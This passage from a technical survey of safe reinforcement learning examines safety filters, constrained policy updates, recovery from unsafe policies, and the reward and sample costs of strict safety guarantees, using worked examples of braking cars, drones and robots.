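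V(z) = zᵀP(k)z

falls whenever the error is large. The set where V ≤ ρ is therefore forward invariant for a large enough ρ. (The paper's threshold for ρ also lacks a factor, the largest eigenvalue of P(k).) But P depends on k, so each gain vector has its own invariant set. The proof gives no reason why the error should stay in one of these sets after the network switches to another gain.

Switching between stable controllers can make a system unstable. For example, an error e that follows ë = −ke − 0.1ė behaves like a weight on a lightly damped spring, and it dies away for k = 1 and for k = 9. But if the controller uses k = 1 whenever the error's magnitude is growing and k = 9 whenever it is shrinking, the oscillations grow without limit. The soft spring lets the weight travel far and the stiff one pulls it back hard, so its speed more than doubles between one pass through zero and the next.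 A single matrix P for which V decreases under every gain in the table would rule this out, but the paper doesn't provide one.

In simulation the quadcopter performed well. The paper ran 40 flights of ten seconds with each of four ways of choosing from the table:

| Choice of gains | Average reward | Switches per flight | Largest pitch angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | −1,873 | 27 | 0.314 rad |
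| Trained network, 10% random choices | −1,914 | 206 | 0.314 rad |
| Trained network, 30% random choices | −2,143 | 515 | 0.320 rad |
| Random choices only | −2,353 | 987 | 0.328 rad |

No flight broke a safety limit. Choosing at random lowered the reward but hardly changed the largest pitch angle, which fits the claim that safety comes from the table and not from the network. But forty flights without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of several percent. Random switching is also a mild test, because the dangerous sequences time each switch to add energy to the error. The paper mentions a minimum holding time for each choice, which would make such sequences harder to produce, but the proof doesn't use it. The holding time can't have limited the random policy much, since that policy switched at almost every one of the 1,000 time steps.

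### What a filter has to know

All of these methods move the difficulty from learning to modelling. On a wet road, a filter computed for a dry one commands braking that the car can't deliver. Training the policy can't correct this, because the error is in the filter.

A designer can allow for disturbances with a known bound. Suppose a slope or the wind changes the car's deceleration by up to ±0.5 m/s². The filter should then compute the safe set with only 7.5 m/s² of braking, so h = 15x − v², and add 0.5 m/s² to the braking it requests. At 10 metres and 12 m/s, h falls from 16 to 6 and the required braking rises from 7.33 to 7.75 m/s². At 9.5 metres and the same speed, the car would be outside the new set, although it was well inside the old one. If the disturbance is unbounded, as with Gaussian noise, no filter can guarantee invariance with certainty.

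A valid controlled-invariant set is as necessary as a model. Yang, Chen and colleagues assume that the designer has a valid barrier function, but their car-following example shows how easily this assumption fails. Their barrier, h = d − 1.8v, requires a gap of 1.8 seconds. With the lead car at 16 m/s, their equations give ḣ = 20.5 − 0.82v under full braking, which is negative above 25 m/s. A car 54 metres behind at 30 m/s has h = 0 and therefore leaves the set even under full braking. One of their test runs also starts at 30 m/s, but 100 metres behind, which gives the filter enough room to slow the car in time.

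### The network behind the filter

Without its filter, the network may be unsafe during and after training. In both tests by Yang, Chen and colleagues, the plain network was still unsafe when training ended. Training with a filter does little to make the network itself safe. If a car's network always outputs "coast", the filter brakes in time and the car never crashes, so the reward does not train the network to output anything else. If a designer removes the filter after a thousand accident-free episodes, the car may crash in the next one.

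Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Learn With Imagination*, try to make the network safe as well. During training, they put the implicit safe set algorithm between the network and the robot, and use the simulator to compute how much worse the safety index would have been without the algorithm's correction. Training limits the expected maximum of this difference over an episode, so the network can learn from an accident without the robot having to experience it.

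After each training epoch they ran the network for 10,000 steps without the filter. The safety cost was close to zero but not zero, and their theorem for the unfiltered network guarantees safety only in expectation. The filter intervened less often as training progressed, whereas a network trained behind the same filter without the extra cost kept depending on it. Fewer interventions matter for a robot that can't run a simulator while operating. If the robot can run one, keeping the filter is safer, and Oh and colleagues prove that a sufficiently permissive filter need not reduce the reward that the best safe policy can achieve.

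## When no safe update exists

Methods that constrain each policy update need at least one permitted update at every step of training. One always exists when the policy is safe, meaning each Cᵢ is at most zero, because leaving the parameters unchanged (θ̇ = 0) then satisfies every constraint, with or without the quadratic term. Training may stall, but the constraints never force the parameters out of the safe set.

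The algorithm in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) changes a policy only if it can infer from the data, with enough confidence, that the change is an improvement. On a cart-pole task with a well-chosen learning rate, the policy improved steadily, though more slowly than with an unconstrained policy gradient. With small amounts of data, the algorithm stalled and did not update the policy at all.

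Sampling error can also make a safe policy look unsafe. Suppose the true value of C is −0.01 but the estimate from a batch of episodes is 0.02. Keeping the current policy then violates the estimated constraint, and there may be no update that satisfies it. The current policy is still safe, but only more episodes can distinguish this case from a real violation.

### More parameters than constraints

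When the current policy is unsafe, the linearised constraint requires the cost to fall, so leaving the policy unchanged is not permitted. Sun and colleagues conclude that a permitted update still exists if there are no more constraints than parameters, which would guarantee one for almost any network.

A safe update exists if the gradients ∇Cᵢ are linearly independent. Let A be the matrix whose rows are these gradients, and let b be the vector with entries −αCᵢ. The velocity Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹b then satisfies every inequality with equality. If the gradients are dependent, extra parameters may not make a safe update possible.

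Consider a drone that has to get past two obstacles standing side by side. The parameter θ₁ shifts its path left or right and θ₂ shifts it up or down. The collision constraints are

C₁ = 1 + θ₁ − θ₂² and C₂ = 1 − θ₁ − θ₂².

At (0, 0) the drone flies between the obstacles, too close to both, and each constraint equals 1. The gradients are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). With α = 1, the two inequalities require θ̇₁ ≤ −1 and θ̇₁ ≥ 1, so no update satisfies both. Yet safe policies exist, such as (0, 2), where the drone passes well above the obstacles and both constraints equal −3.

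Training is unlikely to land exactly on such a point, but landing near one is also a problem. At (0, t), for a small positive t, the inequalities require θ̇₂ to be at least (1 − t²)/(2t), which is about 5 at t = 0.1 and 50 at t = 0.01. A finite step proportional to this velocity can easily leave the region where the gradients are accurate.

A single constraint can also be impossible to satisfy if it is violated and its gradient is zero. Suppose the braking car always arrives at 20 m/s, a collision has an undiscounted cost of 1, and the limit on expected cost is 0.01. The car brakes at 8 m/s² once the wall is θ metres away, so it crashes in every episode when θ is below 25. The expected cost is 1 for all such θ, so C = 0.99 and ∇C = 0. The constraint becomes 0 ≤ −0.99α, which no update can satisfy.

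Basing the cost on the square of the impact speed would fix this example. That square is 400 − 16θ, so the cost would fall whenever the car brakes earlier. FISAR's navigation task uses a similar cost, which rises towards the centre of each obstacle.

With sampled episodes, the missing gradient is easy to overlook. If the policy varies its braking point at random but still crashes every time, the estimated gradient is just noise around zero. The estimate is almost never exactly zero, so the projection formula still returns an update. This update points in a random direction and gets longer as the noise gets smaller.

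### Conditions that ensure an update exists

Mestres and colleagues do not rely on counting constraints. Their robust safe gradient flow uses three conditions that optimisation theory calls constraint qualifications.

| Condition | In plain words | What it provides | Can training check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mangasarian-Fromovitz | At a safe θ, some direction lowers every constraint that is at its limit | Permitted velocities other than zero, at that θ and close to it | At the current θ, but not at points it has yet to reach |
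| Slater | At an unsafe θ, some velocity satisfies every inequality with room to spare | A permitted velocity at that θ | At the current θ, as far as the estimates are accurate |
| Constant rank | The inequalities that hold with equality keep the same number of independent gradients nearby | A velocity that does not jump as θ changes | Not from a single point, because it concerns a whole neighbourhood |

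In the drone example, the Mangasarian-Fromovitz condition holds at the safe point (0, 1), where both constraints are at their limit and increasing θ₂ lowers both. Some velocity satisfies the inequalities strictly, so it still satisfies them after a small change in θ. Mestres and colleagues use this argument to prove that permitted updates exist in a neighbourhood of the safe parameter set. Farther from the set, they assume Slater's condition, which is close to assuming that a permitted update exists.

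The quadratic term makes this assumption harder to satisfy. With one constraint, a permitted velocity exists only if ‖∇C‖² ≥ 2ακC, so a nonzero gradient can still be too small relative to the violation. For the drone at (0, t), the linear inequalities have a solution for every t > 0, but with α = κ = 1, the quadratic ones have a solution only when t ≥ 0.58. Reducing κ to 0.1 lowers this limit to 0.22, but it also makes the upper bound on the safe step size, κ/L, ten times smaller.

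More generally, a velocity v that satisfies each linear inequality with a margin m also satisfies the quadratic versions if κ‖v‖²/2 is below m. The corresponding lemma in the paper is wrong as printed because it computes v without the margin, so at least one inequality holds with equality and leaves no room for the quadratic term.

Mestres and colleagues point out that Farkas' lemma can test the linear inequalities. They have no solution exactly when there are weights wᵢ ≥ 0 for which

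Σ wᵢ∇Cᵢ = 0 and Σ wᵢCᵢ > 0.

For the drone at (0, 0), equal weights cancel the gradients while the violations add up to 2. A linear program with one unknown per constraint can look for such weights at every update, but its reliability depends on how accurate the estimates of C and its gradient are. Mestres and colleagues argue that, under their conditions, the estimated problem has a solution with high probability if there are enough episodes, but their convergence theorem assumes that a solution exists at every update.

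### When the permitted step is too short

Even when a permitted velocity exists, training may be unable to take a long enough step. CPO requires each update to remove the whole violation C, and to first order the shortest step that does so has length C/‖∇C‖. If this length exceeds the radius of the trust region, no permitted update exists.

CPO uses a matrix H to measure a step's length by how much the step changes the action probabilities. Achiam and colleagues define s = ∇Cᵀ H⁻¹ ∇C and show that the shortest step to the linearised boundary has squared length C²/s. In the practical algorithm, a trust region of size ρ permits squared lengths up to 2ρ. An unsafe policy therefore has no feasible update exactly when C²/s > 2ρ, and the algorithm can check this before solving for the update.

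When the check fails, CPO takes the recovery step

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − √(2ρ/s) H⁻¹∇C.

This step ignores the reward. Achiam and colleagues justify its direction by considering the case where the overlap between the two regions shrinks to a single point. That point is then the only permitted update, and it coincides with the recovery step. A line search follows, as after an ordinary update.

The paper describes this step only for a single constraint, which is the case in its experiments. For the drone at (0, 0), lowering one collision cost raises the other. The step is also undefined when ∇C = 0, because s is then zero.

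Requiring a smaller cost reduction makes it more likely that a permitted step exists. With FISAR's 2% target, the shortest permitted step is one fiftieth as long as CPO's. *SB-TRPO* (Kanwar, Wagner and Ong, 2025) instead requires a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction possible within the trust region. It combines the reward and cost gradients so that the update achieves this fraction, and uses any remaining room in the trust region to increase reward.

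For example, with the disc constraint C = ‖θ‖² − 1 at θ = (1.2, 0), ∇J = (1, 1) and a trust region of radius 0.1, CPO's recovery step is (−0.1, 0), which lowers the reward by about 0.1. Mixing that step with a full-length reward step, so that half of the reduction in C remains, gives about (−0.05, 0.02). This lowers the reward by only about 0.03, but the policy stays unsafe for longer. If the gradient of C is zero, the largest possible reduction is also zero, so an update exists but nothing directs it towards safety.

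C-TRPO, the algorithm in *Embedding Safety into RL*, reshapes the trust region so that it contains only safe policies. If the current policy is safe, keeping it is therefore always an option. The guarantee did not fully hold in experiments by Belouadah and colleagues, where C-TRPO finished above the cost limit of 25 on three of nine tasks, with costs between 28 and 35.

### Recovering from an unsafe policy

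If a permitted update velocity exists at every point on the way back to the safe set, FISAR's inequality makes the violation shrink at least exponentially, but it may never reach zero. With the quadratic term, training cannot stop at an unsafe policy while a permitted velocity exists, because zero velocity is not permitted there.

Mestres and colleagues also prove that one finite step can restore safety if the violation is small. Let v be the velocity of the update, L the Lipschitz constant of ∇C and h the step size. The estimated violation must be below

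h(κ − Lh)‖v‖² / (2(1 − αh)).

If it is, and the batch contains enough episodes, the next policy satisfies that constraint with probability at least 1 − 2δ. For the disc with exact estimates, h = 0.1, α = κ = 1 and ∇J = (1, 1), a policy at (r, 0) qualifies only if r is at most about 1.009. From (1.2, 0), one update lowers the violation only from 0.44 to 0.38.

Belouadah and colleagues prove a weaker result for CSPO, their method from June 2026. CSPO adds a correction to a Lagrangian objective, so the correction competes with the reward. It is based on the shortest step back to the boundary, and a setting φ determines what fraction of the violation the correction aims to remove. For small enough learning rates, and ignoring the clipping of the correction's weight, the violation is certain to fall only while

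C > G_J · G_C / φ,

where G_J and G_C are upper bounds on the lengths of the reward gradient and the cost gradient. Their product limits how fast the pursuit of reward can raise the cost.

Below this threshold the violation may grow. At (1.2, 0) on the disc, with ∇J = (1, 1) and φ = 0.85, following the reward raises C at a rate of 2.4, while the correction lowers it at only 0.37. The violation therefore grows unless the Lagrange multiplier is already large enough to make up the difference.

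Belouadah and colleagues also propose an adaptive φ, equal to the violation divided by the cost limit d and capped at 1. This avoids tuning but weakens the guarantee near the boundary. For violations smaller than d, the threshold becomes √(G_J · G_C · d).

In tests on three simulated robots, CSPO took an average of 2.3 to 4.2 epochs to recover where the cost gradient was small, and 5.3 to 7.5 where it was large. The paper attributes the difference to CSPO making shorter corrections when the gradient is large. However, the comparison does not control for the size of the violation, so the large-gradient cases may have started with worse violations. The paper's measure of how often a policy is unsafe also leaves out the first 30% of training, when a randomly initialised policy would do most of its recovering.

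In *SafeMPO*, Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler (2026) separate the recovery from the network's weights. They first compute an improved policy without a network, and prove that this step contracts towards the set of safe policies. They then train the network to imitate the result. In their experiments, even the simplest version matched or outperformed carefully tuned baselines.

Copying error matters because the network controls the machine. Suppose each computed step multiplies the distance to the safe set by 0.9, and copying can add an error of up to 0.01. Repeated updates then guarantee only that the distance, in the limit, is at most 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1. To guarantee that the network becomes safe, the copying error has to shrink, or the computed policy has to aim for a point inside the set.

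### A car with weaker brakes

A safety filter may likewise find no action that meets its condition, but a moving car cannot stay where it is while the software searches. In the earlier example, a car 10 metres from the wall at 12 m/s had to brake at 7.33 m/s² or more. The filter was designed for brakes that can reach 8 m/s². If they reach only 6 m/s², no available action satisfies the filter's condition.

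Full braking is still the best response, but the car needs 144/12 = 12 metres to stop and hits the wall at about 4.9 m/s. Relaxing the filter by raising α from 1 to 3 does not help. It lowers the required braking to exactly 6 m/s², so the condition has a solution at that moment, but the car still needs 12 metres to stop.

The error is in the safe set. For brakes that reach at most 6 m/s², the right function is h = 12x − v², not 16x − v². Its value here is −24, so this state is already outside the corrected set. Inside that set, the filter never requires more braking than the brakes can deliver. It also acts earlier. At 20 metres and 12 m/s, with α = 1, it requires 2 m/s², compared with 0.67 m/s² for the old filter.

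The definition of a control barrier function includes the input limits, requiring that at least one admissible action satisfy the barrier condition at each state. A designer who computes the set first and adds the input limits afterwards loses the guarantee that such an action exists. Sun and colleagues' version requires every admissible action to satisfy the condition, which is presumably a slip.

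### Finding a safe policy to start from

Anytime safety requires a safe initial policy, because recovering from an unsafe one means running unsafe policies in the meantime. Cao and colleagues show by induction that if the first policy is safe and every projection finds a permitted update, all later policies are safe. They suggest starting from a backup policy that stabilises the system.

For simple machines, an engineer can write a safe initial policy by hand. This worked for the single integrator in RL-SGF's navigation experiments, but the differential-drive robot started from random parameters, which were usually unsafe.

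Wendl and colleagues obtain their cautious fallback policy from recorded data or a simulator. This policy can perform badly at the task, as long as it is safe on the real machine. Learning to recover in a simulator is harmless, but differences between the simulator and the machine can make the resulting policy unsafe.

If a safety filter runs from the first episode, the network itself does not need to be safe. Li and colleagues report no violations during training with this approach. It requires a safe initial state and a simulator accurate enough for the filter, instead of a safe initial policy.

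Testing a candidate policy on the real machine is itself risky. To show with 95% confidence that a policy crashes in at most 1% of episodes, an engineer needs about 300 test episodes without a crash, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is just under 0.05. The policy's expected cost should also be somewhat below the limit. If it is exactly at the limit, sampling error will put the estimate above the limit in roughly half of all batches, and training may begin with an unnecessary recovery step.

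## What the guarantees cost in reward

A safety guarantee that holds throughout training can reduce reward. If it only slows the updates, training takes longer to reach the best safe policy, and the loss is temporary. The loss is permanent if the guarantee rules out that policy or every sequence of updates that leads to it.

Experiments usually report only the sum of the two kinds of reward loss at the end of a run, and it is often small. RL-SGF earned more reward than every baseline in its navigation tests, and PPO with the implicit safe set filter earned 94% as much as plain PPO. The two kinds of loss are easier to separate in small examples.

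### A slower approach to the limit

Suppose the reward is J(θ) = θ, the constraint is C(θ) = θ − 1 ≤ 0, and training starts at θ = 0. The reward gradient alone would move θ at speed 1, but the linearised update constraint limits the speed to α(1 − θ), so θ increases at speed min(1, α(1 − θ)).

With α = 0.5, the limit applies from the start. The remaining distance is e^(−0.5t), so reaching 0.99 takes ln(100)/0.5 ≈ 9.2 time units. With α = 20, training moves at full speed up to 0.95 and then slows down, reaching 0.99 after about 1.03 time units. Without the constraint, it would take 0.99 time units.

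A large α makes training more sensitive to errors in the estimates of C, though. Suppose training takes steps of size h = 0.05 and each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. Near the limit, each update multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − αh and adds αh times the error. A small α averages the errors over many updates, but when α = 20, αh is 1 and each update adds the full error.

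| α | Time to reach 0.99 | Total reward lost to the constraint | Standard deviation of θ near the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.2 | 1.5 | 0.0011 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 0.5 | 0.0016 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 0.02 | 0.0038 |
| 20 | 1.03 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

Longer steps can overshoot even with exact estimates. With α = 20 and h = 0.08, training reaches 0.96 after 12 updates and 1.024 after the 13th. The finite-step proof does not cover this case because it requires h ≤ 1/α = 0.05.

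The short steps that curvature requires also lower reward temporarily, and this can last longer than any practical training run. The general bound on L gave a safe step size of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for long episodes. With that step size, covering a distance of 1 at unit speed would take 2 million updates.

### Better policies beyond unsafe ones

A robot drives past a pillar towards a goal. Its parameter θ is how many metres to the right of the pillar's centre it passes, and it hits the pillar if θ is between −1 and 1. The goal lies to the right, so the reward is −|θ − 3|. With the safety constraint C = 1 − θ² ≤ 0, the safe parameter set has two separate pieces, θ ≤ −1 and θ ≥ 1.

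Training that starts at θ = −2 moves right and stops at −1 with a reward of −4, although θ = 3 is safe and earns 0. Every continuous path to θ = 3 crosses unsafe values, so a method that keeps every intermediate policy safe can't follow one. RL-SGF's finite steps can't jump across the gap either, because each step must land in a ball that contains the current θ and lies entirely inside the safe set. A direct jump to θ = 3 would do no harm, but the value and gradient of C at −1 provide no evidence that θ = 3 is safe, though a simulator could.

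The convergence theorems for these methods guarantee only convergence to a KKT point, and θ = −1 is one. The constraint creates a local optimum there that the reward alone does not have.

Whether the safe policies are connected also depends on which parameters the policy has. Suppose the robot has a second parameter, the distance it drives before stopping, and the pillar is 5 metres ahead. A robot that stops after 4 metres is safe for every θ. Training could shorten the drive, move θ to 3 and lengthen the drive again without running an unsafe policy. But the robot gets little reward when it stops early, so a method that follows the reward gradient would not take this route. The lost reward would then come from the learning rule, not the safety guarantee.

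### What safe exploration can find

In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) prove how much a robot can learn while running only safe policies. The robot knows its constraints but not its equation of motion, so it uses its measurements to compute a set of models that very probably contains the true one.

Each plan must obey the constraints and end in a known safe set under every candidate model. Under at least one of these models, it must also pass through a state where the motion is still too uncertain. When the robot carries out the plan, it either reaches that state and takes a measurement there, or departs from the path that model predicted, which reveals an error in the model.

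With probability at least 1 − δ, the robot never breaks a constraint, and the exploration ends after a finite number of plans. By then the robot can recognise as safe every policy that is safe with a margin ε and connected to a known safe policy through other such policies. Prajapat and colleagues state that running only safe policies can't be expected to discover safe policies without such a connection. Their basic exploration is not guided by the reward, so it could take a detour like the pillar robot's early stops.

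Learning the whole model first would waste time on regions that don't matter for the task. The second algorithm, SageDynX, compares the highest reward possible under any model not yet ruled out with the reward that a safe plan is sure to earn. It stops exploring when the two differ by no more than a fixed multiple of ε. The final policy's reward is then within that amount of the reward of the best connected safe policy.

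The guarantee requires a known safe starting set and known bounds on the noise and on how irregular the motion can be. SageDynX also needs an accurate model inside the safe set from the start. The margin ε can't be smaller than a value proportional to the noise, and the reward guarantee covers a finite planning horizon. Prediction errors can also grow with each planned step. An error that grows by 10% per step is about 117 times larger after 50 steps.

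Prajapat and colleagues tested SageDynX on a simulated drone with six state variables and a racing car with four, using ten random seeds each. They measured how far each vehicle strayed from the path of a controller that knew the true physics. SageDynX accumulated about a tenth as much deviation as two baselines, one that never learned and one that explored for 500 or 1,000 steps before it pursued the reward. Computing a control sequence for the car took 32 milliseconds on average, fast enough for real-time use.

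### Regions and filters that are too small

A certified region or a filter causes a permanent loss if it excludes the best safe policy. Suppose the filter for the braking car is designed for brakes of only 4 m/s², so it keeps the car in the set v² ≤ 8x. At 20 m/s, the car has to start braking 50 metres from the wall and takes 5 seconds to stop. With the correct value of 8 m/s², it could coast for another 25 metres and then brake, which takes 3.75 seconds in total. The filter adds 1.25 seconds to every approach at that speed, and further training of the policy can't remove the delay.

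SafeAdapt's lower reward on the largest Frozen Lake grid may be a loss of this kind, though that result comes from very few runs. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives another example, in which a robot learns its own filter. Without the training term that discourages unnecessary restrictions, the filter still worked, but the robot did worse at balancing a pole on a cart.

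A barrier filter can be too strict even when its safe set is correct. With α = 1, a car 30 metres from the wall at 20 m/s must brake at 6 m/s², although it could safely coast for another 5 metres. A small α in the filter permanently rules out such late braking, whereas in the update constraint it only delays reaching the best policy.

### A filter that costs nothing in the long run

Oh and colleagues prove that the permanent loss disappears if the filter is as permissive as safety allows. Let Ω* be the largest controlled-invariant set that avoids failure. A perfect filter replaces an action only if the action might take the system out of Ω*, and the replacement always keeps the system inside. If every training episode starts in Ω*, three results follow:

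1. Every trajectory stays in Ω*, whatever policies training produces.
2. A learning algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes with bounded rewards also converges behind the filter.
3. If a policy earns within ε of the best possible reward behind the filter, the policy and filter together earn within ε of the best policy that never fails.

The third result follows from comparing two equations. Write φ(s, a) for the action that the filter passes on when the policy proposes a. The best achievable value behind the filter satisfies

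V(s) = maxₐ { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γE[V(s′)] },

where the maximum is over all actions and s′ is the next state. As a runs through all actions, φ(s, a) runs through exactly the safe ones. The maximum is therefore the same as a maximum over safe actions only, and that second equation defines the best value without failures. Because γ is below 1, the equation has only one bounded solution, so the two values are equal.

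For this argument to hold, the filter must be able to output every safe action, but it doesn't have to leave safe actions unchanged. The gauge map, for example, changes most proposed actions, yet it would preserve the best reward if its polytope were exactly the set of safe actions.

The theorem assumes that the physics, the reward and the filter stay fixed. *FAITH* (2026) trains the filter together with the policy, so the theorem applies to it only once the filter has stopped changing. The theorem also gives no rate of convergence, which Oh and colleagues leave to future work.

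More importantly, the third result assumes a nearly optimal policy, which training a neural network may not find. With a perfect filter, the pillar robot's parameter could safely move from −1 through 0 to 3, because the filter would stop the robot before it hit the pillar. But a stopped robot gets little reward, so gradient ascent might still stay at −1. The policy is also nearly optimal only among policies that never fail. If an occasional crash saves time and reduces reward only slightly, a policy that accepts crashes can get more reward.

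### Tests with an exact and an approximate filter

Oh and colleagues tested the theorem on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robots. A two-wheeled robot either had to reach a goal among four pillars or drive quickly around a circle, in both cases without crossing a square wall. They first trained a fallback policy and a network that estimates how safe a state is. From these they built two filters:

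- The rollout filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy. It permits the action if the robot comes to a stop without a violation.
- The value filter does not simulate anything. It trusts the network's estimate, which can be wrong.

Soft actor-critic (SAC) trained the policies behind both filters. The baselines were CPO and SAC without a filter, where a violation ended the episode. Each method ran with five random seeds, for 100,000 steps on the goal task and 150,000 on the circle task.

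The rollout filter allowed no violations on either task, while the value filter allowed some, but fewer than either baseline. On the goal task, both filtered policies earned about as much reward as unfiltered SAC, and CPO matched them only in a longer run. On the circle task, the policy with the rollout filter learned fastest and earned the most reward, perhaps because the filter kept it from wasting time on collisions.

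The experiments support the claim that a good filter need not lower the reward. They don't test the theorem exactly, because neither filter is perfect. The rollout filter rejects any action after which its fallback policy fails to stop the robot in time, even if a better fallback would succeed. The violation counts also cover only the task policy's training, and exclude the fallback policy's 2 million training steps, which were 13 to 20 times as many as the task policy had. CPO also had a smaller network than SAC, with layers of 64 units rather than 256.

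### Many proposals, one action

Even if a filter does not lower the highest reward a policy can earn, it can make the best policy hard to find. In the earlier braking example, the filter turned every proposal below 7.33 m/s² into 7.33, so the network could not learn from small changes to those proposals, even if braking at 8 would earn the most reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing.

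Random exploration may not help. If the network's proposals average 3 with a standard deviation of 1, only about one in 130,000 exceeds 7.33 and shows that harder braking earns more.

Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways of training with a filter. The first treats the filter as part of the environment. Many algorithms then learn a critic, a network that estimates the value of each proposed action. A perfect critic would give the same value to all proposals that the filter turns into the same action, leaving no gradient among them. An imperfect critic can accidentally help, because its errors give those proposals different values. The second approach makes the filter part of the policy and differentiates through it. The gradient then loses every component perpendicular to the boundary of the safe action set, regardless of the critic's accuracy.

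Both approaches provably have the same best achievable value, so aliasing affects only learning. For A2C, which samples its actions and uses a critic that evaluates only states, the two approaches also provably produce identical updates.

A common remedy is to subtract w‖a − φ(s, a)‖² from the reward, which penalizes the distance between the proposed action a and the filtered action φ(s, a), with w setting the strength of the penalty. The network that proposes 3 then gets a higher reward for proposing 4, even though the car brakes equally hard in both cases. A policy that proposes only safe actions incurs no penalty, so the best achievable reward stays the same in principle. But a policy that explores by adding random noise to its actions is penalized whenever it samples an unsafe one, which can push it away from the edge of what is safe.

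The experiments covered a pendulum, a quadrotor, a building's energy system and navigation around obstacles, with seven training runs each. Without penalties, TD3, an algorithm with a deterministic policy, did much better on all but the pendulum when the filter was treated as part of the environment than when training differentiated through it. Several runs that differentiated through the filter failed to converge. Penalties fixed these failures, and differentiating through the filter then matched or beat the other approach, though it needed 3 to 12 times as much computing time. With A2C, penalties helped on three tasks and slightly lowered the reward in navigation, where the best path runs close to the obstacles.

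Treating the filter as part of the environment is not always enough for the policy to learn. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that some runs on a cart-pole balancing task stopped learning. In one of them, the filter mapped 55% of the action range to a single action, and the critic's values varied by less than 0.001 across the range, compared with 1.14 in a run that learned normally. The paper uses the same kind of distance penalty to restore the gradient. Without a remedy, a stalled run loses reward permanently, even though the filter does not harm the best policy.

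### Raising reward and lowering risk in one step

The linearised update constraint lets a policy's cost rise while it is below the limit. Hao and colleagues' cone-constrained policy optimization (CCPO) is instead designed to raise the reward and lower the risk at every update.

CCPO measures risk with a function F between 0 and 1. If m(s) is the severity of a violation in state s, and zero for a state that obeys the safety rule, then

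F(s) = m(s) + γ(1 − m(s)) E[F(s′)].

F(s) is zero exactly when the policy, starting from s, never violates the rule. If every violation has severity 1 and the first one comes after N steps, F(s) is γᴺ, so an early violation counts more than a late one. The risk R(θ) is the average of F over the starting states.

Let g = ∇J be the direction that raises the reward fastest, and k = −∇R the one that lowers the risk fastest. They conflict when g · k is negative. CCPO then removes from each direction the part that opposes the other:

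g⁺ = g − (g · k/‖k‖²) k, k⁺ = k − (k · g/‖g‖²) g.

The update is a sum of g⁺ and k⁺, weighted so that both contribute the same length. For g = (1, 0) and k = (−1, 1), the corrected directions g⁺ and k⁺ are (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), and their weighted sum is about (0.29, 0.71). This update raises the reward at a rate of 0.29 and lowers the risk at a rate of 0.41. Adding g and k directly would give (0, 1), which doesn't raise the reward.

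Curvature can cancel these gains if the step is too long. Hao and colleagues prove that one update raises reward and lowers risk if the step size is below 1/(2L) for both objectives, where L is the Lipschitz constant of each objective's gradient. This limit does not depend on how strongly g and k conflict. The proof requires exact gradients and fails if g and k point in exactly opposite directions.

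That exception matters because g and k are exactly opposed wherever the best policy under a risk limit reaches that limit. Close to such a point, the gains become very small, and CCPO switches to lowering the risk alone, which may reduce the reward. When a policy is completely safe, its risk is at its minimum of zero, so ∇R is also zero and CCPO follows the reward alone. That update can make the next policy slightly unsafe.

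CCPO therefore doesn't keep a set of perfectly safe parameters forward invariant. Another theorem shows that the risk comes within a chosen distance of its minimum after finitely many updates and stays there. The theorem assumes that the risk gradient is never small while the risk is far from its minimum. Within this low-risk region, training gets close to a stationary point, which may not be the best policy.

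In a braking task much like the running example, CCPO's policy was safe from all 15 test states after 1,600 updates, and its cost averaged 1.05% above the optimum. CPO was also safe, but its cost was 39% above the optimum. The other three baselines, including PPO-Lagrangian, failed from at least one state.

Hao and colleagues also ran four navigation tasks from Safety Gymnasium with five random seeds. The table shows the share of episodes with a violation, followed by the return. PCRPO also projects conflicting gradients but weights them equally. FRI learns which states its policy can keep safe.

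| Method | PointGoal | CarGoal | DoggoGoal | RacecarGoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCPO | 4.9%, 23.7 | 0.5%, 28.6 | 0.3%, 25.1 | 4.5%, 13.9 |
| CPO | 50.2%, 22.4 | 46.9%, 12.7 | 4.8%, 25.7 | 26.1%, 17.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 46.5%, 19.3 | 48.5%, 25.8 | 3.3%, 21.9 | 17.6%, 3.3 |
| PCRPO | 42.8%, 22.0 | 11.9%, 24.9 | 16.8%, 8.8 | 6.6%, 15.2 |
| FRI | 4.8%, 18.1 | 6.6%, 30.7 | 8.3%, 10.1 | 83.6%, 25.9 |

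On the first three tasks, CCPO had few violations and a return at or near the highest. On RacecarGoal, greater safety reduced the reward. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, which limit the average cost and don't try to avoid every violation. At the end of training, CCPO still had a violation in about one in 20 PointGoal episodes.

### The price in data

Strict safety also takes more episodes to learn. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, compare two goals for a task with S states, A actions and H steps per episode. Under the relaxed goal, the final policy's reward may be up to ε below the best, and its expected cost may exceed the limit by up to ε. The strict goal allows the same loss of reward but no excess cost. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their algorithm needs

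SAH³/ε² episodes for the relaxed goal and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) for the strict one.

The Slater constant ζ is how far below the limit the safest policy can bring the expected cost. The strict goal takes H²/ζ² times as many episodes as the relaxed one. With 100 states, 4 actions, H = 50 steps and ε = 1, the relaxed formula gives 50 million episodes, and the strict one gives 5 billion if ζ = 5.

The extra factor comes from a safety margin. The algorithm aims for a cost Δ below the limit so that estimation errors don't push it over. It can do this by using the safest policy in a fraction Δ/ζ of episodes and the best policy in the rest. This sacrifices up to HΔ/ζ in reward, since an episode can earn at most H. Keeping the sacrifice to ε/2 requires Δ = ζε/(2H). The algorithm must then estimate costs to within about Δ instead of ε, and the number of episodes needed grows with the inverse square of the allowed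 error.

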